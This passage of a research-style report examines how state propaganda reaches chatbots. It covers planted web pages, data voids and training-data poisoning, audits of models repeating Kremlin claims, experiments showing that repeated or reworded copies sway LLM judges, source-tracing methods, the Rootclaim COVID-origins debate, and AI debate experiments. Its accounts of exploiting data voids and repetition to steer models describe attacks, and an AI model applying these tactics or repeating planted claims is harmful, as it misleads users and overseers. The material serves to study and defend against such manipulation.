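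Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions, are stronger evidence because its staff wrote them for internal use. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 documents from 2023 to 2026. They set out plans for Wikipedia-style sites and about 200,000 German web pages to influence search engines and chatbots. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went up before the hosting company blocked them. Because this was a separate operation, the documents make it more likely that the Pravda network has the same aim but don't prove it. They also don't show that the tactic works.

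### How a planted page gets into an answer

A planted page can influence a model through its training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and what a model learns there can affect its answers for as long as people use it, without any link to the original page.

The best evidence for this route comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of Chinese web text with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents in the collection, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers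 in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Messing, who co-wrote the study, later found that newer models complete phrases from state media at higher rates than the models in the study.

China also censors competing accounts, which Russia cannot do on the English-language web. The study therefore shows that state media can influence a model through training, but not that the Pravda network has done so.

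The other route is live search, in which a chatbot looks for pages when a user asks a question, reads some of them and writes its answer from what it finds. A new page can affect answers within hours, though a developer can also block it quickly. Many of the best sources are missing from these searches. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that premium newspapers usually have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while Russian, Chinese, Qatari and Turkish state media are free.

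Planted pages have the most influence in a *data void*, a subject on which a search finds few or no good sources. If 100 planted pages make the same claim, they are 5% of the pages on a subject that 1,900 good pages also cover, but 98% if only two good pages cover it. Search engines don't choose pages at random, but even a good ranking can't return a good page if none exists.

An invented event tends to create its own data void. Reporters don't write about villages where nothing happened, so a false report of a village's capture may be the only report there is.

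### Six audits with very different results

The most widely cited measurement comes from a March 2025 report by Sadeghi and Blachez for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test the next month, reusing five of NewsGuard's prompts. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an October investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), looked for Russian state sources of any kind.

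Three more audits appeared in 2026. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest audit.

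| Audit | Questions | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Prompts about 15 false claims | Ten leading chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages, 300 answers | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek V3.2 | 18% cited a Russian state source |
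| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from ten articles, in three languages | One model each from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral | 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate view |
| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only, 128 answers per model | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | Five leading models | Under 10% agreed with a Kremlin narrative |

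### Why the rates differ

The audits counted different things. GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim and then warned the user about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. Claude therefore presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers (0.70 × 0.28), and Mistral in about 34% (0.71 × 0.48).

ISD counted citations, not false statements. Some of its questions were about real subjects, such as Ukraine's trouble recruiting soldiers, and a Russian source can be right about those. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or scoring rules, so outsiders can't check the accusation.

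The choice of questions matters at least as much. If *v* is the share of questions that fall into a data void, then

overall rate = v × (rate in voids) + (1 − v) × (rate elsewhere)

Suppose, with invented figures, that models repeat a false claim 30% of the time in voids and 1% elsewhere. If 5% of questions fall into voids, the overall rate is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 2.5%. An auditor who asks only questions that fall into voids will report 30%. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of questions.

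The audits fit this pattern. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 citations of Pravda sites, almost all in response to the ten narrowest of their 13 prompts. Greene and Shapiro found lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine than for questions built from propaganda. In ISD's audit, chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

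An average can also hide large differences between chatbots. Nearly all the Pravda citations in the April 2025 test came from Copilot, which answered each of the ten narrow prompts eight times. It therefore cited Pravda in roughly 40% of its 80 answers, compared with 8% overall. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a since-retired model that had been available only to developers, not to ordinary ChatGPT users.

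Sadeghi and Blachez infer that LLM grooming is working. Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because they can find nothing better. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of prompts, not just narrow ones. This is not a strong argument, because even a successful campaign would have little effect on subjects with plenty of good sources. The citations also show only what happened in live search, since a model that learned a claim in training may repeat it without citing anything.

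Alyukov and colleagues have a better argument that the network doesn't target data voids. The network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. A void explains why a chatbot relies on a page that someone planted, so the two explanations are compatible.

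Greene and Shapiro provide the best evidence about everyday use, because they asked far more questions and collected about three answers to each from every model. Most people who ask about Ukraine will rarely get Kremlin propaganda presented as fact. This is less reassuring for an overseer checking claims about obscured events, since good sources on such events are often scarce.

### What models do when documents disagree

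A planted page about an obscure claim closely matches questions about that claim, which gives it an advantage in relevance. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models preferred more relevant passages, and others in which they preferred text written by language models.

Their own experiment tested reputation and repetition. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. Every table had the same format, so writing style could not affect the result. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

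The researchers then showed the models one government table and two copies of a social media user's table. All 13 models now favoured the social media version, although the second copy added no new information. Repetition shifted their answers by about 30 percentage points on average. When two users supported the same version in a single table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

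Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model, while keeping most of its original preferences. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a chatbot that reasons at length may do better.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested models as judges of news reports. They made up 80 false claims about invented people and counted how many each model accepted.

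| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so their approval had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Rewording the claims made a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted every false claim that came in three different versions. When told that identical copies had a common source, it accepted none, but somebody had to find that out first. Much stronger models are now available, and they may handle copies better.

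Models can also recognise a bad source and use it anyway. *The SMeL Test* (2025) told models to disregard untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had nothing reliable. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed almost every time. They did much better when a good source contradicted the bad one, but in a data void there is no good source.

### Tracing the capture of Volnoye to its origin

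Historians trace copied accounts to a common origin before counting them. The same method works on one of GDI's test questions, which asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. GDI states that it had not.

1. List the reports and the source that each one names. Claude said that all the reports it found came from Sputnik and TASS, two Russian state outlets, and that both cited Russia's Defence Ministry.
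2. Compare the wording. The answers that GDI reproduces repeatedly say that the "Yug battlegroup" had "liberated" the village. Some also spell the region "Dnepropetrovsk", which follows the Russian name. Reporters working independently in Ukraine would be unlikely to choose the same words.
3. Find the earliest version. Russian state media reported the ministry's announcement on 19 July 2026.
4. Look for a source outside this chain. Claude found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or from two groups that map the front line, the Institute for the Study of War and DeepState.

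All the reports therefore come down to one announcement by a party to the war. Suppose the ministry would announce the capture 95% of the time if it had happened and 30% of the time if it had not. Suppose also that the groups mapping the front would miss a real capture one time in ten. On these invented figures, an overseer who started at even odds would have odds of

(0.95 ÷ 0.30) × (0.1 ÷ 1) ≈ 0.32

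to 1 that Russia held the village, or about 24%. The number of websites that repeated the announcement makes no difference.

Mistral was much less consistent. GDI asked it the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from a statement that there was no evidence to an unqualified "Yes".

### How much of the tracing a machine can do

Software can find simple copies. Metales and colleagues split each article into overlapping runs of five words and compared the sets of runs, A and B, from two articles:

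similarity = (runs in both A and B) ÷ (runs in either A or B)

A score of at least 0.6 counted as a sign of copying. Among 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, the method linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. It detected 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and ending, but none of the 200 articles that language models had reworded. It would also miss the Pravda network's translations, because articles in two languages share hardly any five-word runs.

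The researchers also measured what share of the names in a later article were missing from an earlier one. Independent reporters usually add new names, while someone who only rewrites an article does not. This test separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of real news articles that drew on the same source.

Removing detected copies still helped the judges a great deal. When phi4 saw all the reports, it accepted between 57% and 67% of the planted lies. When it saw only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the lies spread by plain copies, 14% by rewrites, and 34% by rewrites with invented details. It also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. The method cannot catch outlets that agree on a lie and then write separate stories about it.

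*Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows a method from Islamic scholars, who judged reports about the Prophet by the chain of people who had passed them on. Its software does not count two accounts as corroborating each other if their chains share an origin, and it passed all eight control tests in one experiment. But the software needs a record of each chain, which people who plant stories have good reason to hide.

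An AI judge can therefore trace copies automatically when the pages name their source or repeat its words, but not yet reliably when someone has disguised the connection. Even an undisguised copy can go undetected. In ISD's audit, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an article by the Russian state outlet RT and listed it beside verified sources.

### Whether to use lists of trusted sources

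Blocking known propaganda sites takes less work than tracing every claim. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies blacklist Russian state sources or label them clearly. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from their training data.

Blocking sites doesn't necessarily remove their claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, though the sample is too small to show an effect either way. Waight and colleagues found a similar limit in training data, where only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from a known government or news site.

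Critics also object that a list reflects the bias of whoever compiles it. Dawn's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that conservative advocates in the United States accuse fact-checkers of censoring right-wing content, an accusation fact-checkers reject. Governments also have reasons to control such lists. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* describes Russian state-backed projects that use the language of fact-checking to endorse official claims and dismiss others. Estonia's government sponsors a benchmark that ranks models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics in Russia's "strategic narratives", according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). A true statement can suit a Russian narrative, so a good score does not necessarily mean that a model is accurate.

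*SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, cites a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues that partly answers this objection. The study found a high level of agreement between different ratings of news sites, so the ratings are not just one group's opinion. But the raters may share the same outlook, so they are not fully independent.

A more serious problem is that a source can be generally unreliable but right about a particular event. Nazi Germany correctly blamed the Soviet Union for Katyn while the Allied governments stayed silent. A filter that blocked Iranian state-linked media would have removed the Mehr video in which Bellingcat identified an American missile. Schuster and colleagues likewise write that no ranking of sources is perfect for every context.

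A list is easier to defend if it records facts that others can check, such as who owns a site, whether it is under sanctions and whose articles it reposts. People who disagree about whether Sputnik is trustworthy can still agree on who funds it. A chatbot can then use a page from a listed site and tell the reader where it came from, as Claude did with the Volnoye claim.

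## The COVID-19 origins debate: two human judges and missing data

An overseer who traces reports to their origin learns how many sources there are, but not how much weight to give each one. People who agree on most of the facts can still disagree enormously about how to weigh them, as two debaters and two judges did over the origin of COVID-19. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The virus may have passed to people from animals sold at the city's Huanan Seafood Market, or it may have escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related bat viruses. China has withheld or destroyed evidence about both possibilities, and the question is still open.

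### The bet and the judges

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million, founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions with explicit probabilities. It starts with prior odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. Rootclaim concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, accepted the bet, although the stake was a large part of his savings.

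The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the fullest account of the debate (Alexander, 2024, in *Practically-A-Book Review*). He held the stakes for a $1,000 fee and finished about 90% sure of a natural origin, so he isn't neutral about the verdict. But he reports Wilf's objections at length.

The debaters advertised for judges on a forum for Alexander's readers. They agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a Stanford doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with an MIT doctorate and experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. The debate took about 15 of those hours, and the judges spent the rest checking the debaters' claims and writing their decisions. Each could choose a natural origin, a lab leak or a draw.

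The debate had three sessions. The first covered the early cases. The second covered the virus's genes, with the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin standing in for Wilf. The third covered how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides presented for 90 minutes and then answered questions for three hours.

In February 2024 both judges decided for a natural origin. Miller had estimated beforehand that each judge had a 20% chance of voting against him, which gave him a 4% chance of losing both votes (0.2 × 0.2). That calculation treats the judges as independent, but they heard the same arguments from the same people, so the same mistake could easily have misled both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Forecasters at the Good Judgment Project put a natural origin at 75% around the same time, but they had used the debate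 as a source.

### The first cases at the market

The first officially confirmed patient was a market vendor who fell ill on 11 December 2019. The next four were vendors too, and about half of the first 40 had links to the market.

Miller asked how likely this would be if the virus had come from the laboratory. About one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so he put the chance that the first known case would be there at 1 in 10,000. He expected a natural outbreak to begin where people sold wild animals, which makes the likelihood ratio in favour of a natural origin about

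1 ÷ (1/10,000) = 10,000

Wilf disputed both probabilities. Infections from a laboratory could have spread unnoticed until they reached a place where they would form a visible cluster. Huanan was the largest seafood market in central China, with poor ventilation, 10,000 visitors a day and vendors who came back every morning. Later outbreaks, such as one in Beijing in 2020, also began in seafood markets, though nobody thinks the virus jumped from live animals there. Wilf therefore thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. He also put the chance that a natural outbreak would first appear at Huanan below 3%, because the SARS virus had mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. On those figures the ratio is at most

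0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3

Most of the gap comes from the choice of comparison class. Miller compared the market with everywhere a resident of Wuhan might work, while Wilf compared it with places that could turn a few infections into a noticeable outbreak. Miller also argued that the market was only the 1,600th most popular place in the city by phone check-ins, but Wilf replied that people don't check in at seafood markets.

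Miller argued that the later market outbreaks started with infected goods, which would make them a poor guide to how a laboratory virus would spread. *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (Alexander, 2024) cites an investigation that traced the Beijing outbreak to imported salmon. But Beijing's disease control centre took part in that investigation, and the Chinese government was promoting the theory that frozen food had brought the virus into China. Miller's argument about the rate of spread was better. Cases at Huanan doubled about every 3.5 days, as they did elsewhere, so the market does not seem to have spread the virus unusually fast.

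Wilf also suspected that doctors had found market cases because they were looking for them. This is a reasonable worry about cases from January 2020, when the authorities added a market link to the diagnostic criteria, but such a bias doesn't explain the earliest cases. In one group of hospitals, 10 of the first 19 patients had market links, and doctors had admitted them before anyone identified the market as a risk.

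Wilf also lacked a reliable case from before the outbreak at the market. Connor Reed, a British man living in Wuhan, said he had caught the virus in November, but he told one outlet that he had spent two weeks in hospital and another that he had gone home within about a day. Wilf complained that his opponents rejected Reed's account while accepting an anonymous interview as evidence that another patient had fallen ill on 16 December rather than 8 December. He was right to ask them to apply the same standard to both, although Alexander found that hospital doctors and a published table also supported the later date.

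Any theory of a much earlier start also has to explain why the outbreak was so small. An extra four weeks would allow eight more doublings, or 2^8 = 256 times as many infections. Wilf answered that the virus might have spread more slowly at first.

### The furin cleavage site

The virus's spike protein contains a *furin cleavage site*, a short stretch where the human enzyme furin cuts the protein. This cut helps the virus infect cells in the airways. No other known virus in its immediate family has such a site. In the virus's genome, the site appears as 12 genetic letters in a row that are missing from BANAL-52, its closest known relative.

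In 2018 the Wuhan institute and American partners applied for a grant, called DEFUSE, to add such sites to bat coronaviruses. Deigin argued that someone in Wuhan had gone on to do this. He added that the insertion encodes the amino acid arginine in a way that is common in animals and rare in viruses.

Miller accepted that the site was unusual, but thought an engineer would be even less likely to build it this way. Engineers normally used a different sequence, which virologists expected to work better. The insertion also does not line up with the three-letter groups in which cells read genes, which would serve no purpose in a laboratory. HKU1, a natural coronavirus, has a 15-letter insertion in a similar place. The funder had rejected the DEFUSE proposal, which had assigned the engineering to the University of North Carolina.

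Deigin suggested that the researchers might have wanted a natural-looking virus, which would explain the odd features. Rootclaim's method sensibly requires anyone who uses this explanation to multiply by the probability that the researchers had such a plan, which reduces the explanation's weight.

Alexander collected the ratios that the debaters, the judges and two observers (himself and Daniel Filan) gave to each item. Each figure in the furin column below is the product of three ratios, one each for the insertion, its odd form and the codons it uses for arginine.

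| Person | First cases at the market | Furin cleavage site | All the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 4,000 to 1 natural | 200 to 1 natural | 5 × 10^20 to 1 natural |
| Wilf | 2 to 1 natural | 25 to 1 lab | 533 to 1 lab |
| Stansifer (judge) | 2,000 to 1 natural | 20 to 1 lab | 1,302 to 1 natural |
| Van Treuren (judge) | 1,000 to 1 natural | 4 to 1 lab | 285 to 1 natural |
| Alexander | 500 to 1 natural | 25 to 1 lab | 17 to 1 natural |
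| Filan | 333 to 1 natural | 24 to 1 lab | 25 to 1 natural |

Miller meant his total as a provocation. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 as an example of what the method would give without any allowance for human error, and Miller responded by multiplying about twenty factors of his own. Alexander later apologised for showing Miller's total beside Wilf's cautious published figures.

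Even without Miller, the highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of almost 700,000. The two judges and two observers differ by a factor of 77. That gap didn't affect the verdict, because all four favoured a natural origin. In a closer case it would matter a lot, since multiplying the odds by 77 turns a probability of 20% into 95%.

Everyone except Miller thought the furin site favoured a laboratory, so the main disagreement was about the market. If the others had used Wilf's ratio of 2 for the market and changed nothing else, Alexander would have put a lab leak at 94%, Filan at 87%, Van Treuren at 64% and Stansifer at 43%. So Wilf was largely right that the case for a natural origin depended on the market, though the judges found the rest of the evidence close to balanced.

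### Rootclaim's objections to the verdict

Wilf did not change his mind. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he argued that he had deliberately avoided extreme figures, that Miller had not, and that the judges had ended up with "some average of the two". He said he could have put the chance of the furin site evolving naturally at one in a million, but used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his reasoning.

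The table supports only part of this. For the market, an even compromise between 4,000 and 2 would be about 89 (the square root of 4,000 × 2), but the judges chose 2,000 and 1,000, close to Miller's figure. For the furin site, they stayed near Wilf's figure. The judges don't seem to have averaged the two sides' figures, but they may well have weighed a figure that allowed for error against one that did not.

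Better arithmetic might not have changed the result. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before adding a calculation, and doubted that the calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren thought such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity" and was relieved when his calculation agreed with his intuition. Alexander's first calculation gave a 99.999% probability of a natural origin because of errors, and he had planned to ignore it and keep believing 90%. Their numbers partly reflected opinions they had formed in other ways.

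Wilf's general point about extreme ratios is sound. If a DNA test has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a random person, a match still doesn't make the odds of guilt a billion to one, because laboratories make mistakes and people plant evidence. The same correction applies to Miller's 1 in 10,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that his argument is wrong, and that in that case the first cases would appear at the market 10% of the time. The probability under a lab leak is then

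0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0051

and the ratio falls from 10,000 to about 196. The small chance of error now accounts for almost all of the result.

This kind of humility can also go too far. Alexander imagines a hundred absurd reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone who is only 99% sure that each is false would conclude that the sun has a 37% chance of rising (0.99^100). Alexander divided his market ratio by five because Wilf held his view so strongly, and he admits the figure was a blind guess.

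Multiplying ratios also assumes that the items are independent given the origin. Suppose a laboratory had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing an odd furin site and a 1 in 20 chance of adding an odd amino acid just before it. Multiplying gives 1 in 200. But researchers who were already testing unusual sites might make the second choice half the time, which would raise the combined chance to 1 in 20. Over twenty items, errors like this can produce an absurd total even when each figure is reasonable.

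The competing claims were also vague. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objects that "lab leak" combines several hypotheses. A laboratory could have released an engineered virus or an unmodified one collected from a bat. The furin site is evidence for an engineered virus, but does little to distinguish the release of an unmodified virus from a natural outbreak. A single ratio for "lab leak" therefore depends on how much probability the person choosing it gave to each kind of leak.

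Wilf thought Miller's skill had also affected the outcome. In his closing argument, he conceded that Miller probably knew more about the origins than anyone in the world, but said that getting the inference right mattered more than winning arguments over details. In *COVID origins debate* (Wilf, 2024), his reply to Alexander, he regretted that Alexander had not found time to understand the full analysis. He later proposed written debates, which would reduce the advantage of a good memory and give both sides time to check claims.

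Rootclaim's record can't show whether its method is better than ordinary judgement. Rootclaim counts its analysis of a chemical attack in Syria as a success, but the report that supposedly confirmed the analysis came from volunteers associated with Rootclaim, and Western governments still reject the conclusion. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in the method and have them analyse the same question separately. Wide disagreement would show that the method is unreliable even if nobody knew the true answer, though agreement would not prove them right, since they might share bad assumptions.

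### What China withheld and what silence can show

Chinese authorities killed the animals at the market without testing any raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the virus, and told nearby farms to kill theirs. They also denied that the market had sold raccoon dogs, but a virologist's photograph from 2014 and a survey for an unrelated study of tick-borne disease showed that it had. Both are strong evidence because nobody produced them to support a position on COVID-19.

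The World Health Organization's advisory group on origins, SAGO, listed other gaps in June 2025. China had not supplied hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, detailed information about the animals in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work done and the safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

The missing laboratory records are weak evidence of a leak if the Chinese government would probably have withheld them anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would withhold them 95% of the time after a leak and 80% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2. The second figure should be high because officials also suppressed information that pointed to the market. In January 2020 police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for writing about seven cases there. China had promised to clean up such markets after SARS, so it also had a reason to hide a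 market origin.

No infected animal was found, but nobody tested the raccoon dogs at the market, so the lack of a positive test has a ratio close to 1. If investigators had tested them, and a natural origin gave an 80% chance of finding the virus, a negative result would have favoured a lab leak by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Researchers did test 15 raccoon dogs from suppliers in January 2020, and all were negative, but the tests could detect only a current infection. Wilf and Alexander gave the lack of an infected animal a ratio of 4 in favour of a lab leak, while both judges gave it 1.

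Swabs from the market cannot replace samples from the animals themselves. The swabs contained plenty of raccoon dog DNA, but the virus turned up most consistently alongside DNA from a species of bass, which cannot catch COVID-19, so infected people had probably contaminated the stalls. Antibody tests on animal traders helped investigators trace SARS, but they would not help now because most traders have probably caught COVID-19 from other people since.

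The best evidence about the laboratory also comes from before anyone had a motive to hide it. In 2019 the institute's researchers and their partners submitted a catalogue of their viruses to a journal, and it contained nothing close enough to turn into the pandemic virus. They could still have had unpublished samples. Van Treuren thought there was about a 1 in 1,000 chance that they had a suitable virus, but raised it to 1 in 100 because he found the institute's refusal to share its database odd. This is the clearest example of a judge estimating how much withheld data should count as evidence, and the increase seems large given how secretive China was about everything else.

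Selective release of data is harder to correct for. The maps of early cases, which both sides used, depend on Chinese hospital records. If officials had removed cases far from the market, every analysis based on the maps would contain the same error. Alexander doubts that officials were organised enough to do this, since they let many people leave Wuhan before restricting travel on 23 January. This is a reasonable argument against an elaborate deception, but it does not rule out missing records.

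### Where the question stands

Before the debate, *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms* (Fairfield, 2022) noted that some experts considered a natural origin settled, while others found the evidence weak. SAGO said in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, either directly from bats or through another animal. It added that it could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident without the information it had requested from China.

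American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy favoured one with low confidence. The CIA also came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence. In intelligence reports, confidence levels describe the quality of the information, so "low confidence" does not mean a low probability. The agencies have published little of their evidence, and counting how many favour each origin would not be much use because they share sources.

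The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) nevertheless presents a laboratory as the pandemic's origin. According to *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026), the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries in July 2026 revived the dispute. The White House accused Fauci, formerly the government's best-known infectious disease expert, of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026). Fauci's diaries may show whether somebody tried to influence scientists or spy agencies, but they are much weaker evidence of what happened in Wuhan, because people can try to protect a theory even when it is true.

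The scientific argument has also continued. In an August draft, Weissman (2026) disputes an influential 2022 paper that placed the start of the pandemic at the market, arguing that cases were already fairly widespread before the first market-linked cases. Weissman considers a laboratory origin much more probable, but says this analysis does not bear directly on other natural-origin theories.

None of this settles the question, so an overseer should reject an AI model's answer that states either origin as fact. An answer that leans towards a natural origin is defensible if it also says that the case for it depends heavily on the market and that China has withheld the early sequences and laboratory records that could change it.

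## Experiments with AI debaters: when argument helps a judge find the truth

Both judges in the Rootclaim debate decided that COVID-19 had a natural origin, but nobody can yet check whether they were right. Researchers need many judges and questions with known answers to measure whether argument helps judges. Several groups have run such experiments with AI debaters.

### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks a winner, and the training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) explain in *Research update* that a judge who cannot assess a whole answer may still be able to settle a dispute if the debaters narrow it down to something the judge can check.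 For example, someone with no time to read a 300-page report can look up the one page the debaters disagree about. The proposal assumes that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. But debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, and dishonest arguments may also be persuasive.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. In most experiments the assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in a similar position to the judge when they decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

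Many of the early experiments hid a story from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a version in which the story is 5,000 to 8,000 words long and the debaters can show the judge certified quotations from it. The judge knows that these quotations are genuine, even if the argument around them is misleading. Judges in these experiments did better with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, human judges in consultancies made many mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can point out what is missing.

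### Debates about COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people who already hold strong views. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether pregnant women are at greater risk of severe illness. From 650 survey respondents, the researchers selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

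Each judge marked a claim true or false and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of argument from one or two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the judge answered again. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448 with two.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
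| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 percentage points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while the difference for sceptical judges was 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

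How often judges switched answers in the consultancy sessions helps explain the poor result. Judges who started out wrong switched 74.7% of the time when a consultant argued for the right answer, and judges who started out right switched 50.7% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. A judge who has just been persuaded to switch can therefore give the new answer a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 (0.747 ÷ 0.507).

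Consultancy would look better with a more reliable adviser. The same breakdown implies that judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. If an adviser is right with probability *q*, the judges' expected accuracy is

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

When *q* is about 0.70, this equals the 70.1% that judges reached after debate. If people respond to other advisers as they did to these consultants, an adviser who is right more than about 70% of the time would help them more than debate did. Debate is therefore most attractive when the overseer has little reason to trust a single model, which is often the case with obscured events.

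Debate also improved the judges' calibration, the match between their confidence and how often they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence (as a fraction) and the result. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so after consultancy they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

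One weakness is that all the judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, at 63.2% against 61.4%, but careful people may learn more from an argument.

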